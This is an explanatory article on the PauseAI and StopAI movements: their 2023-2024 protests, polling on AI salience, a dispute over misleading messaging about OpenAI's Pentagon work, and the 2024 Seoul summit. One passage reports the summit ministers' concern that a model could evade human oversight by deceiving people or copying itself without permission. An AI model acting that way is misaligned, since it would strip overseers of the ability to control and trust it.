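# PauseAI and StopAI: the 2024 protests and the pause movement's choice of tactics

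## The pause movement and public attention to AI risk in 2023 and 2024

PauseAI and StopAI are activist groups that want governments to halt work on the most powerful artificial intelligence. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023. It asks governments to pause the training of frontier models, those at least as capable as any yet built, until developers can prove them safe and keep them under democratic control. Former PauseAI members started StopAI in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2024. It demands a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work.

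The groups also protest differently. Civil disobedience differs from a lawful demonstration, such as a rally on a public pavement, because participants openly and nonviolently break the law and accept arrest for their cause. Neither includes violence, which is the use or threat of force against people or property. Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, an article for Fortune, that both groups condemn violence but split over civil disobedience, which PauseAI rejects and StopAI's founders insisted on.

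### The open letter of March 2023

Developers build a large AI model in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips process data for weeks or months. A pause would stop new runs above some level of capability and leave existing models in use. The idea reached a wide public through *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with threats to human existence. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had released GPT-4 earlier that month.

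The letter's signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the laboratories would not agree quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The laboratories and outside experts would spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, which independent auditors would then oversee. The signatories expressly said that they were not asking for a pause in AI development in general. They did not explain how anyone would measure whether a planned model exceeded GPT-4, or how an inspector would confirm that a laboratory had stopped. The most obvious way to do this is for governments to track large pools of computing power, which the signatories requested but listed among longer-term reforms.

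The Decoder's *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio* named some of the best-known signatories, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio. The Future of Life Institute counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May 2023, and the total later passed 31,000, though signing was free and did not commit anyone to further action.

### PauseAI's protests in 2023

PauseAI grew directly out of the letter. According to Goldman, the letter inspired the group's name, and the Future of Life Institute later became its largest single funder. Meindertsma had put his job on hold because he was worried about AI, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. The group dates its public life from a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels on 23 May 2023, but its own list of events includes earlier protests at Google DeepMind in London from 19 May and at OpenAI in San Francisco on 20 May.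 Westminster Extra's *Warning… ‘governments are racing ahead’ with AI* describes two campaigners at the London protest setting up a table and a banner and handing out academic papers and chocolate brownies.

In *The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels*, a report for Politico, Volpicelli (2023) counted five people at the Brussels protest. Microsoft was holding an event on AI that morning. PauseAI (2023) chose the company because it had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and, in the group's view, was racing Google and Anthropic to build more powerful systems. Politico and Euronews both covered the protest despite its small size.

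The demand in Brussels went further than the open letter. PauseAI argued in its press release that companies will not stop voluntarily, because a company that stops alone loses ground to its competitors, so governments must make them stop. Countries face the same problem with one another, so the group said the pause had to be international and that a summit was the way to get an agreement. PauseAI's *Towards the next AI Safety Summit (Seoul 2024)* described persuading one government to host such a summit as the group's primary goal, with a binding treaty to follow. The group cited the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which states phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as an example of what summits can produce.

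Within weeks of the first protests, the British government announced an AI Safety Summit for November. PauseAI has drawn attention to the timing. The timing alone is weak evidence that the protests had any influence, because thousands of researchers and executives had already signed public warnings about AI and ministers had many other reasons to act.

PauseAI tried to build pressure before the summit with simultaneous protests on 21 October 2023. The organisers announced them on the forum LessWrong, in *Tomorrow, the largest AI Safety protest ever*, for seven places in six countries: San Francisco, Boston, London, The Hague, Ottawa, Melbourne and Copenhagen. They asked politicians to ban companies from building superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. They wanted the rules to apply before training starts because, they argued, a new capability is very hard to contain once it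 exists. They asked companies only to say publicly that they would support a pause in principle.

An attendee in San Francisco estimated that 30 to 40 people took part, about four in five of whom the attendee already knew from Bay Area circles that discuss AI risk. The attendee guessed that 2,000 to 3,000 passers-by and drivers noticed the protest during its two hours, and saw no sign yet of an independent protest movement. These are one person's estimates, but a sympathetic participant had little reason to understate the turnout.

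An organiser put the cost of the protest at around $2,000, excluding their own salary. An attendee objected that the protesters bore most of the cost themselves, and that valuing their time at $100 an hour or more would bring the true figure above $10,000. The organiser agreed that the time mattered and argued that demonstrations are effective because people are willing to give it.

PauseAI demonstrated again on 1 November at Bletchley Park, the English country estate where the summit opened that day. The open letter had asked for a six-month pause, but PauseAI (2023) now called for an "immediate and indefinite pause" on frontier AI research and development. Meindertsma justified the urgency by saying that forecasters in 2020 had expected human-level AI in 2055, but that the average prediction was now 2026. Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, had already said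 that a pause would be premature.

PauseAI gave no turnout for the day, and neither did *What happens in Bletchley, stays in…*, Rowley's (2023) report for the Islington Tribune. Rowley described rain, high metal fences, road blocks, and tens of police officers on foot, on bicycles and on horses. Protesters could not get near the delegates. New Scientist also covered the protest. Inside, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged risks from AI, including the difficulty of controlling it. PauseAI called this an important first step but far from enough, because the declaration included neither a treaty nor a pause.

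### Opinion and salience

Some people who worried about AI doubted that the protests were a good idea. One critic, replying to the October announcement *Tomorrow, the largest AI Safety protest ever*, called protest a "symmetric weapon" because it works as well for a wrong cause as for a right one. The critic argued that posters strip an argument of its nuance, that a movement has difficulty changing its position after committing to it in public, and that people who understood AI would do more good by research. The critic also thought protests could not raise awareness any further, since the public and policymakers already knew about the problem.

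Another commenter disputed that last point. This person had found that people outside technology circles were open to the idea that AI might cause human extinction but knew of it only from fiction. The commenter argued that protest could change that, because people judge how serious a danger is partly by whether anyone seems alarmed. If those who predict a catastrophe never protest, a bystander may reasonably conclude that they do not expect it soon.

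Whether the public already "knew" depends on whether one measures opinion, which is what people answer when asked about an issue, or public salience, which is how much the issue is on their minds when nobody has raised it. Pollsters measure opinion with closed questions, which name the subject and offer a choice of answers. They can measure salience with open questions, which let respondents name the subject.

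Polls showed wide public support for the pause movement's aims. PauseAI cited a US survey from spring 2023 in which more than 60 per cent supported a pause, and by October the organisers were citing figures of over 70 per cent for slowing AI down. In a British poll by YouGov and the campaign group Control AI, 74 per cent thought it crucial to prevent AI from exceeding human capabilities and 60 per cent backed a global ban on AI smarter than humans, according to the Campaign for AI Safety (2023). Campaigners selected or commissioned these polls, and a word like "crucial" in a question invites agreement, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. A later survey by Gallup (2025) and Telescope, with no pause campaign behind it, points in a similar direction. Large majorities of both Republicans and Democrats held the government at least partly responsible for addressing AI's potential harms,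 though this is a weaker position than supporting a pause. Gallup also found that nearly all Americans regularly used products containing AI and that almost two-thirds did not realise it.

Few Americans named technology as the country's most important problem shortly after the open letter. Gallup regularly asks about 1,000 American adults, by telephone, to name the most important problem facing the country. Respondents answer in their own words and may name more than one problem, and Gallup sorts the answers into categories. It had no separate category for AI in 2023 or 2024, and the nearest was "advancement of computers/technology". Gallup (2023) interviewed 1,013 people between 3 and 25 April 2023, and the equivalent of two of them gave an answer in that category.

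The table gives the percentage of Americans who named each problem in selected months. The survey data come from Gallup for April 2023, Gallup (2024) for the next three rows and May 2024, and Gallup (2025) for October 2024.

| Month | Government or poor leadership | Immigration | Cost of living | Environment or climate | Computers or technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 18 | 8 | 9 | 1 | under 0.5 |
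| October 2023 | 19 | 13 | 14 | 3 | none |
| November 2023 | 19 | 15 | 10 | 2 | none |
| March 2024 | 19 | 28 | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| May 2024 | 21 | 18 | 12 | 2 | under 0.5 |
| October 2024 | 17 | 21 | 14 | 2 | under 0.5 |

The share of Gallup respondents who mentioned technology reached 1 per cent only in March and April 2024. In March, seven of 1,016 respondents mentioned it, while 271 named immigration. None did in October or November 2023, the months of PauseAI's international protests and the Bletchley summit.

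Gallup asks for the most important problem, so the measure misses people who would have ranked AI fifth or tenth. Someone afraid of losing a job to AI might also have said "unemployment", and Gallup would have counted the answer under that heading. When Gallup (2023) asked American workers directly in August 2023, 22 per cent worried that technology would make their job obsolete. But unemployment never drew more than 3 per cent in the months for which the technology figures appear above, so few answers about AI can have been counted there.

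Gallup's March 2024 survey shows that the two measures can differ widely within a single poll. When interviewers read out a list of problems, 37 per cent of respondents said they worried a great deal about the quality of the environment, and another 31 per cent said a fair amount. But only 2 per cent named the environment when asked to name the country's most important problem themselves, although climate campaigners had been organising for decades. Most political causes have low salience, and AI was an extreme case.

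If 60 per cent of Americans supported a pause, 600 of every 1,000 adults would say so when a pollster asked, but in most months fewer than five would name technology of any kind as the country's most important problem. Even if five did and all of them wanted a pause, more than 99 per cent of supporters would not have mentioned the subject. The figures come from different surveys and the calculation is only illustrative, but no plausible correction would close a gap of that size.

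A politician has more reason to care how much voters think about a pause than how many favour one. Voters who favour a pause when asked, but otherwise do not think about it, are unlikely to punish a legislator who ignores it, whereas AI companies think about it every day and can afford lobbyists. Many respondents had also probably never considered a pause before the pollster described one, and some might stop supporting it on hearing its drawbacks. PauseAI's supporters could reasonably conclude from the polls that their main task was to make the public, most of whom already leaned their way, think about the issue. A protest that reached the news was one of the few ways a group of volunteers could do that.

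Gallup's question could not have shown whether the protests were succeeding. Even if the San Francisco protest had convinced 3,000 people that AI was the country's most serious problem, a national sample of 1,000 adults would most likely have included none of them.

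## The February 2024 protest at OpenAI

On 12 February 2024 PauseAI returned to OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, where it had first protested in May 2023. OpenAI had just removed an explicit ban on military use from its rules, and the organisers wanted the company to stop working with the Pentagon as well as to stop building AGI. The Pentagon demand was easier to report than a call for a pause. PauseAI held the protest jointly with No AGI, a small group led by Sam Kirchner, who co-founded StopAI later that year.

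### OpenAI's change of policy

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited customers from using its products for activity with a high risk of physical harm, and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. OpenAI then rewrote the page without announcing it, as The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) revealed two days later. The new version still prohibited customers from using the products to harm people or develop weapons, but it no longer mentioned "military and warfare".

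A spokesperson told The Intercept that OpenAI wanted clearer rules and that the ban on weapons and injury applied to armed forces too. He declined to say whether the ban covered all military use. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, thought the new wording left OpenAI room to support military operations as long as it did not help develop weapons.

Anna Makanju, an OpenAI vice president, described the company's Pentagon work in an interview in Davos on 16 January. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024) reported that OpenAI was developing tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to protect open-source software. OpenAI had also held early talks with the government about preventing suicide among veterans. Stars and Stripes (2024) reported that Makanju gave no further details. OpenAI had announced its part in the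 DARPA project in August 2023, five months before it removed the ban.

It is unclear how far the old policy had prevented such projects. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted by Army Technology said the company had not known whether the ban on "military" use allowed them, and wanted the new policy to allow discussions about them. The Washington Times (2024), however, reported that OpenAI had rewritten its rules so that the work could proceed. The relationship was also growing. Roaten (2024) reported for Janes, a defence publication, that a Pentagon official had announced on 31 January, twelve days before the protest, that a research agreement with OpenAI was planned.

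### A small demand and a large one

Holly Elmore, who led PauseAI's work in the United States, started planning a general protest against OpenAI about six weeks ahead. The day after the protest, she explained its demands on the Effective Altruism Forum, which belongs to a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good, many of whom worry about AI. She wrote that after the policy story broke, she made reversing the change the "small ask", a specific demand that gives journalists a reason to cover a protest now. Her "big ask" was always a pause, and she expected most onlookers to learn only that part of the message.

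The policy change was recent, which gave news editors more reason to cover the protest than a long-standing fear of AGI did, and anyone could check it by comparing two versions of a web page. It also gave Elmore an argument for the larger demand, a pause. She told the technology news site VentureBeat that AI companies cannot govern themselves and need external regulation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had boasted in June 2023 that the board could fire him, she said, but he kept his job when it tried in November. Now the company had rewritten its usage policy as well. If OpenAI can drop its own restrictions whenever they become inconvenient, someone else has to impose them, and a pause would be a particularly strict restriction. This argument does not depend on the Pentagon projects being harmful, but it assumes that the usage policy was a commitment by OpenAI, which critics soon disputed.

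PauseAI (2024) demanded on its event page that OpenAI end its relationship with the Pentagon and accept no military clients. The organisers also made the general case for a pause, citing the 33,000 signatures on the 2023 open letter, scientists' warnings that AI could end humanity, and Altman's own remark that developers should slow down if models improve in ways they do not fully understand. They did not mention that OpenAI still banned weapons development, or that the company's known Pentagon work concerned cybersecurity and veterans.

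No AGI had a different reason for opposing OpenAI. Kirchner argued that people get much of their sense of meaning from work and would lose it if AGI did everything for them. He called this the "Psychological Threat", and the organisers listed it on the event page as a reason to oppose AGI even if it kills nobody. He told VentureBeat that researchers should instead pursue whole brain emulation, reproducing the workings of a human brain in a computer.

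PauseAI was willing to accept AGI if developers could make it safe, while No AGI opposed it in any form. The two groups could protest together because both wanted OpenAI to stop developing AGI immediately, and their disagreement would have mattered only if OpenAI had stopped and later sought to resume.

### Outside the headquarters

The organisers scheduled the protest for 4.30 to 6 pm on a Monday, when employees would be leaving work. VentureBeat gave no exact count but reported that dozens of people gathered and pleaded with OpenAI's engineers to stop working on advanced AI. "Dozens" is consistent with an attendee's estimate of 30 to 40 people at the San Francisco protest in October 2023, so the military grievance does not seem to have drawn a much larger crowd.

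The protest did attract a few new people. Mikhail Samin, who took part, recalled in *An EA used deceptive messaging to advance her project* (2024) that three or four pro-Palestinian activists came because they thought OpenAI's military work might help Israel. Samin was working on a website about an AI moratorium at the time. He became the main critic of the protest's message, but thought the event had otherwise gone mostly well.

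VentureBeat's report mentioned no arrests or blocked doors, and quoted no response from OpenAI.

In November 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors because of an alleged threat from someone previously associated with StopAI. PauseAI US, by then a separate organisation under Elmore, responded with a public statement about Kirchner that gave the fullest account of who was in charge of the February 2024 protest. PauseAI US acknowledged working with him on the protest, but said that it had been the main organiser and that the event had followed its own standards of lawfulness and nonviolence. PauseAI US had good reason by then to emphasise its control over the protest and its distance from Kirchner.

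Evidence from 2024 nevertheless supports the claim that PauseAI US was the main organiser. The day after the protest, Elmore wrote that she had run it and handled its media communications almost alone. The day before it, Samin asked her whether he could bring a sign he had designed, and she approved it. Neither of them had any reason then to play down Kirchner's part. But PauseAI's event page described Kirchner as a co-organiser and listed him as one of two contacts, and the publicity included his argument about work. PauseAI US may have run the event, but No AGI had some influence over what it was about. There is less evidence for the claim about conduct, mainly VentureBeat's description of the demonstration as peaceful.

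### Which message reached the press

PauseAI listed coverage by Bloomberg, ReadWrite and VentureBeat. Bloomberg and ReadWrite both put the protest's smaller demand in their headlines. Bloomberg's described a protest focused on military work, and ReadWrite's used the demand that OpenAI stop working with the Pentagon. VentureBeat's headline mentioned military AI before AGI.

The body of VentureBeat's article reversed that order, starting with the protesters' opposition to AI development and then turning to the policy change. It also quoted both organisers on AGI. Other sites then rewrote the article with different emphases. The Decoder's *Pause AI and No AGI activists protest against AGI outside OpenAI office* called AGI the protesters' main concern, while Jobs & Hire's *OpenAI Deleted Ban on Military Use of GPT* (2024) put the military ban first in its headline.

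Elmore's tactic therefore partly worked. The Pentagon issue helped get the protest into the headlines, and people who read VentureBeat's article also learned that the protesters wanted to stop AGI.

PauseAI's main reason for wanting a pause came across less clearly. The organisers' event page opened with a warning that AI could end humanity, but VentureBeat's article did not mention extinction. It attributed the protesters' fears to changes in who holds power and makes decisions, and quoted Kirchner on the loss of meaning. The Decoder repeated both points. Readers could learn that PauseAI wanted a pause until AGI was safe, but not what it thought the danger was. This was one drawback of the partnership, since the journalist had two spokespeople available and took the explanation of the threat from Kirchner.

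Landymore's March 2026 Futurism article, *The Rage at OpenAI Has Grown So Immense*, described the event as a protest against OpenAI's cooperation with the military and did not mention AGI, the subject of the protesters' larger demand. PauseAI's list of milestones records a gathering outside OpenAI's headquarters but does not mention the military.

### The dispute over the Pentagon message

The small demand also caused a quarrel among people who shared PauseAI's fears, partly over a simple mistake Elmore made while drafting the press release. She had quoted OpenAI's charter, which sets out its mission, and then started calling the usage policy the "charter" too. This made the accusation much more serious, because it implied that OpenAI had abandoned its founding principles when it had only changed its rules for customers. Elmore said she spent hours correcting every copy she could find. She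 also told the protesters' group chat that changing the usage policy was far less bad than changing the charter would have been.

Samin accepted that this was an honest mistake. But he objected to the corrected version, which still mentioned the deleted ban on "military and warfare" and then the news that OpenAI was taking the Pentagon as a client. He argued that readers would assume OpenAI was helping with weapons or combat. He had sent Elmore a similar warning on 31 January. The day after the protest, he spoke to three participants who were surprised to hear what the Pentagon work was. All three would have been happy to attend a general protest against the race to build AGI.

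Elmore replied that cybersecurity work was a "foot in the door" for the military, so people who feared AI weapons already had reason to oppose it. But she conceded that she had been too close to the subject to see how a newcomer would read the announcement. She also said she would have removed the language accusing OpenAI of hypocrisy if she had thought it through when she corrected the press release.

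Samin was less convincing when he claimed that the old policy could not have prevented OpenAI from working with the Pentagon under a separate agreement. OpenAI itself had said it was unsure what the policy allowed. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made a more careful version of the point in the same discussion. He argued that a usage policy sets out users' obligations to a company, so a company that changes one has not broken a promise. That is a persuasive description of how such terms work, but a published ban on military use still gives the public some idea of what a company is willing to support. Bloomberg's reporters had also described the Pentagon work as a departure from the ban.

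Habryka had attended an earlier PauseAI protest but stayed away from this one. He did not think military contracts added much to the risk of human extinction, so he would not have counted their cancellation as progress. He also worried that organisers would treat his presence at a protest about pausing AI as support for some other controversial cause. This objection would apply to a small demand even if the publicity were entirely accurate. A concrete grievance can bring in people who care about it and put off people who came for the general demand. The known numbers are tiny on both sides. Three or four pro-Palestinian activists came, while Habryka stayed away and a housemate of Samin's lost interest after hearing what the Pentagon work involved.

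Another commenter in the discussion thought the wording was bad strategy whatever Elmore had intended, because someone who read the flyer and later learned what the Pentagon work was would probably stop listening to the organisation. The commenter added that people who conclude both sides are spinning the facts tend to do nothing, which helps the more powerful side. An activist group with a few dozen protesters therefore has much more to lose from this than OpenAI does.

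Samin wanted effective altruists to create a way to prevent misleading campaigns. Elmore rejected the idea, arguing that PauseAI US was not an effective altruist organisation and did not need the movement's approval. She decided instead that her first employee would check all public communications, because volunteer proofreaders had missed the error.

### OpenAI's military work after the protest

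OpenAI did not meet the small ask. Fortune (2024) reported that by October 2024 the company was seeking military uses it had forbidden a year earlier, although it still prohibited weapons. Elmore was right that cybersecurity would lead to further military work, even if her publicity was misleading about what OpenAI was doing in February.

Protesters returned to OpenAI's headquarters over the same grievance on 3 March 2026, after the company announced a new agreement with the Defense Department. Local News Matters (2026) described picketers with "QuitGPT" signs chanting through a megaphone as employees finished work. Landymore put their number at about fifty, so the crowd was probably about as large as in 2024.

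This time OpenAI made a concession. Altman said it would change the agreement to prohibit the use of its systems to spy on US citizens. A legal researcher quoted by Fortune (2026) said the new language significantly improved the terms on surveillance but did not address autonomous weapons. Altman announced the change on Monday, the day before the protest, so the picket cannot have caused it. By then, Landymore reported, uninstalls of the ChatGPT app had risen by nearly 300 per cent and many users were moving to a competitor. Nearly 1,000 workers at OpenAI and Google had also signed a letter opposing the use of their technology for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. No comparable revolt by customers and employees accompanied the February 2024 protest.

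## The protests in thirteen countries on 13 May 2024

After the February protest at OpenAI, PauseAI turned to governments. On Monday 13 May 2024, its supporters held small, lawful demonstrations in London, San Francisco, New York, São Paulo, Sydney and other cities. The AI Seoul Summit, which South Korea and Britain were co-hosting as the follow-up to the Bletchley Park summit, was eight days away. PauseAI wanted to convince "the few powerful individuals (ministers)" who would attend, according to a website statement quoted in DailyAI's *PauseAI protestors demand a halt to training of AI models* (2024).

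### From a protest to a treaty

PauseAI explained the strategy behind the protests in its *Theory of Change*, a public document it has since revised. In the 2024 version, the group argued that AI researchers were already worried and that most people already wanted AI slowed down, but that neither the public nor politicians felt any urgency. It said protests would attract press coverage, which would make people, including ministers, take the danger seriously. Those ministers would then meet at a summit and negotiate a treaty that would make every country pause at once.

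The document also describes a route that needs no treaty. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips used to train AI, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. PauseAI argued that if any of the three stopped, the whole industry would have to pause. But on its page about the Seoul summit, PauseAI called a summit the only way to achieve a true pause, and it planned the May protests accordingly.

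PauseAI wanted all member states of the United Nations to sign a treaty creating an agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Developers would need the agency's approval to release models and to start large training runs. They could train general systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if they could guarantee safety. PauseAI gave one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training) as an example of a "large" model. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion, so many models far weaker than the most advanced ones would have needed approval.

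PauseAI had good evidence that protests could attract the press, since Politico and Euronews had covered a five-person protest in Brussels in 2023. It told prospective organisers that even a one-person protest could have a big impact if the media noticed. The group said this was because its subject was new, which implies that coverage will become harder to get as the protests become familiar.

There was much less evidence that coverage would create urgency. Gallup's surveys had shown no clear sign of such an effect, although they could not have detected a small one.

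As precedents for the treaty, PauseAI cited the Montreal Protocol, the ban on blinding laser weapons, and the Stockholm Convention of 2001, under which governments banned or severely restricted several long-lasting pollutants, including DDT. These precedents show that governments can agree to give up a dangerous technology, but they are better evidence that a treaty can work once countries have signed it than that countries would sign this one. Chemical companies could develop substitutes for the gases that damaged the ozone layer, and armies without blinding lasers still had other weapons. PauseAI itself described frontier AI as a source of great wealth and power, and the catastrophe the group feared had not happened.

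A plan that needs several things to go right in succession is fragile. Suppose a protest has to get coverage, the coverage has to persuade ministers, the ministers have to agree a treaty, and the treaty has to produce a pause. If each step had an even chance of following from the one before, the plan would succeed about one time in sixteen. Those odds are invented and probably too generous for the later steps. PauseAI could reply that even a slim chance of preventing human extinction is worth a volunteer's afternoon, and that protests also bring in new members.

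### The claim about the Bletchley summit

PauseAI's best evidence that protests could influence ministers was the Bletchley summit. On its page about Seoul, PauseAI wrote that Britain had announced the summit "just 5 weeks after the first PauseAI protest". Readers could easily infer that the protest had caused the announcement, though PauseAI did not say so outright.

The interval is wrong, because the British government announced the summit on 7 June 2023, 19 days after PauseAI's protest at Google DeepMind in London began and 15 days after the one in Brussels. PauseAI had also called a protest in Parliament Square for 8 June "to demand a summit to pause AI development". By then the government had agreed to hold a summit, but not to pause AI development. The organisers had evidently planned the protest without knowing that the government was about to announce a summit.

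PauseAI's account has some merit. The group said its May 2023 protests in London and Brussels had also demanded a summit, so it was asking for one, partly in Britain's own capital, before Britain announced it. Most small protest groups cannot point to such a close match between what they demanded and what happened.

To show influence, PauseAI would need evidence that the people planning the summit knew of the protests before they decided to hold it. It would also need some sign that this knowledge affected the decision, such as an internal email or an official's later account, and a reason to think that Britain would otherwise have held the summit later or not at all. Its page about Seoul offered only the dates. The corrected dates make its case harder because they leave just two or three weeks for a handful of protesters to attract the government's attention and for officials to plan an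 international summit and prepare an announcement.

Other events explain the timing better. The open letter had come out in March, and in May hundreds of AI scientists signed a public warning about the technology, as PauseAI (2023) recalled in a press release that October. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the warning, a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI response to CAIS Statement on AI Risk* (2023) included a call for intergovernmental organisations modelled on the IAEA. A minister was much more likely to hear of these appeals than of two campaigners at a table.

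The open letter also helps explain the protests, since PauseAI took its name from it. People protested in May 2023 because they were alarmed about AI, and ministers were hearing the same concerns from other sources. A protest and a summit would therefore probably have happened close together even if neither had influenced the other.

### How many people came

In London, TIME's Anna Gordon (2024) counted "20 or so" protesters outside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. She described them chanting "stop the race, it's not safe" and listening to a speech by an Oxford undergraduate. WIRED also put the turnout at about 20. In San Francisco, about a dozen people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters, according to the local public broadcaster KQED.

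The San Francisco turnout was well below the 30 to 40 people of October 2023 and the "dozens" of February. The time of day may explain part of the drop. The February protest, also on a Monday, started at 4.30 pm, but the May protest took place in the morning, when many supporters would have been at work. An early version of PauseAI's call to protest listed only San Francisco and Berlin, and wrongly gave 13 May as a Saturday.

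The protest grew considerably in the weeks before it took place. Gordon reported protests in thirteen countries, naming the United States, Britain, Brazil, Germany, Australia and Norway. DailyAI reported protests in fourteen cities, naming New York, London, Sydney and São Paulo. The two figures could both be correct, for example if twelve countries had one protest each and the United States had two, in San Francisco and New York.

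A fifteenth protest may have taken place in Portland, Oregon. A local discussion group, Portland Effective Altruism and Rationality, announced it in *PauseAI Protest*. Its members planned to make signs in the lobby of an apartment building, march to a city square, protest there for an hour, and finish with a debriefing and optional drinks. Either the 14 protests did not include Portland's, or one of the planned protests, in Portland or elsewhere, did not take place.

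Neither total is an independent count. Gordon almost certainly got the number of countries from the organisers, since she was in London and TIME published her article at 4.20 pm Pacific time, almost an hour and a half before the Portland protest was due to start. PauseAI's website now gives the same number, with the same six examples in the same order, so it does not confirm the figure. Plans had also changed before. PauseAI's press release for the October 2023 protests listed eight countries, including Israel and Germany, but the LessWrong announcement the day before listed only six, without those two.

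Any worldwide total has to be an estimate. The London and San Francisco protests drew about 32 people in total, and if DailyAI's figure is right, there were protests in twelve other cities. Those were probably smaller on average, because London and the Bay Area have AI companies and established circles of people who worry about AI.

| Assumed average in the 12 other cities | People in those cities | Worldwide total |
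|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36 | about 70 |
| 8 | 96 | about 130 |
| 15 | 180 | about 210 |

The middle row seems most likely, though the others are possible. A much higher total is hard to believe. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, the director of the British branch recalled that the largest protest before his first year had drawn fewer than 50 people. Even if each of the other twelve cities had drawn nearly 50, the worldwide total would have been only about 620.

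If PauseAI's 130 protesters had gathered in one place, it would have been the group's largest protest by far. Dividing them among 14 cities meant the protests could be described as taking place in "thirteen countries", a phrase Gordon used in her opening paragraph. It also suited a campaign directed at ministers from many governments. The London group chose the best location, outside the department run by Michelle Donelan, who was about to co-chair the ministers' session in Seoul.

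Protests elsewhere were not so well placed. Brazil had decided not to attend the summit, as KQED noted, and Norway did not sign the ministers' final statement, so protesters in two of the six countries that Gordon named had no minister whose signature they could influence. In San Francisco the protesters were addressing OpenAI's employees instead of ministers. One of their signs read "Quit your job at OpenAI. Trust your conscience". An engineer who took that advice might slow OpenAI down slightly but would not bring a treaty closer.

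### What the press reported

PauseAI got a lot of coverage for protests that drew perhaps 130 people. TIME, WIRED and KQED published reports the same day, and DailyAI, a website about AI, followed on 14 May. Other outlets repeated the story second-hand, including Karmactive in *PauseAI Protests Erupt Globally, Calling for Halt on Advanced AI Development* (2024). The original reporting came from cities where the journalists already worked, and it did little more than list the demonstrations in Brazil, Norway and most of the other countries.

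Gordon's article, headlined *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development*, began with the protesters' main demand, that governments regulate AI companies and freeze work on new frontier models. She also explained the fear behind it, which VentureBeat had left out of its February report. One protester, Tara Steele, told her that experts' warnings of catastrophe were not reaching the public. Gordon added that two of the three "godfathers" of deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, believed AI could cause human extinction and that the third, Yann LeCun, strongly disagreed.

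The protesters also gave Gordon more familiar reasons to distrust AI companies. The Oxford student, Gideon Futerman, accused the companies of mistreating workers and stealing other people's work to build their models. Steele, a freelance writer, said demand for her work had fallen sharply since ChatGPT's release, though she was protesting mainly because of the future danger. These grievances appear before extinction in the article and probably made the protest easier for general readers to understand.

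Gordon softened the demand by writing that development could continue if companies let others test their models thoroughly, whereas PauseAI wanted a guarantee of safety before training. She also did not mention a treaty, so TIME's readers would have learned that the protesters wanted a freeze, but not what they wanted ministers to do about it in Seoul.

KQED reported the demand for a treaty in its last paragraph. Meindertsma said in a statement that "the 22 people inside that room in Seoul" were the only ones with the power to stop the race. His number did not match either of the summit's sessions when they took place. Liron Shapira, the group's spokesperson, had a smaller hope, that regulators in Seoul would establish that companies have no right to release ever more advanced AI unilaterally. KQED also made clear that PauseAI was not trying to stop routine AI products.

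DailyAI gave the fullest account of PauseAI's strategy. It explained why the group thought a pause had to be global and reported its demand for an international agency, adding that Sam Altman had suggested one too. Its readers, however, already followed AI news. WIRED covered a disagreement among PauseAI members over whether to use disruptive tactics.

On the same day, OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a faster version of GPT-4 that could respond to sound and video. This was apparently a coincidence, since PauseAI had chosen the date because of the Seoul summit. The launch may have helped the San Francisco protest get coverage, because the dozen people there gave editors a local angle on a story they already wanted. KQED covered both events under the headline *As OpenAI Unveils Big Update, Protesters Call for Pause in Risky 'Frontier' Tech*. But the launch also gave technology reporters something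 else to write about, and no one can tell how many of them would otherwise have covered the protests. OpenAI did not respond to KQED's request for comment.

### What governments and companies agreed in Seoul

In *The AI Seoul Summit*, Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, described the event as a "mini summit" with lower attendance and somewhat less news coverage than the Bletchley summit. National leaders met by video on 21 May, and ministers met in person the next day.

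The leaders of ten countries and the European Union issued the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024). They treated safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals of equal standing, whereas the Bletchley summit had concentrated on safety. They also agreed that their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, should cooperate. Allen and Adamson considered the growth of these institutes one of the summit's substantive results, since Japan, South Korea and Canada were joining Britain and the United States in setting them up.

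At the AI Seoul Summit, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union then adopted the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They acknowledged that a model might pose severe risks if it could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Before the next summit in France, they planned to work out at what level such risks would become severe. China took part in the ministers' discussions but did not sign, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

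The nearest thing to a pause was a set of voluntary promises by sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu.ai (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, AGORA, 2024). Each company promised to publish thresholds beyond which it considered a model's risks intolerable. If it could not keep the risks below them, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

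| What PauseAI wanted | What the participants agreed |
|---|---|
| A binding treaty among all UN member states | A statement of intentions from 27 countries and the EU |
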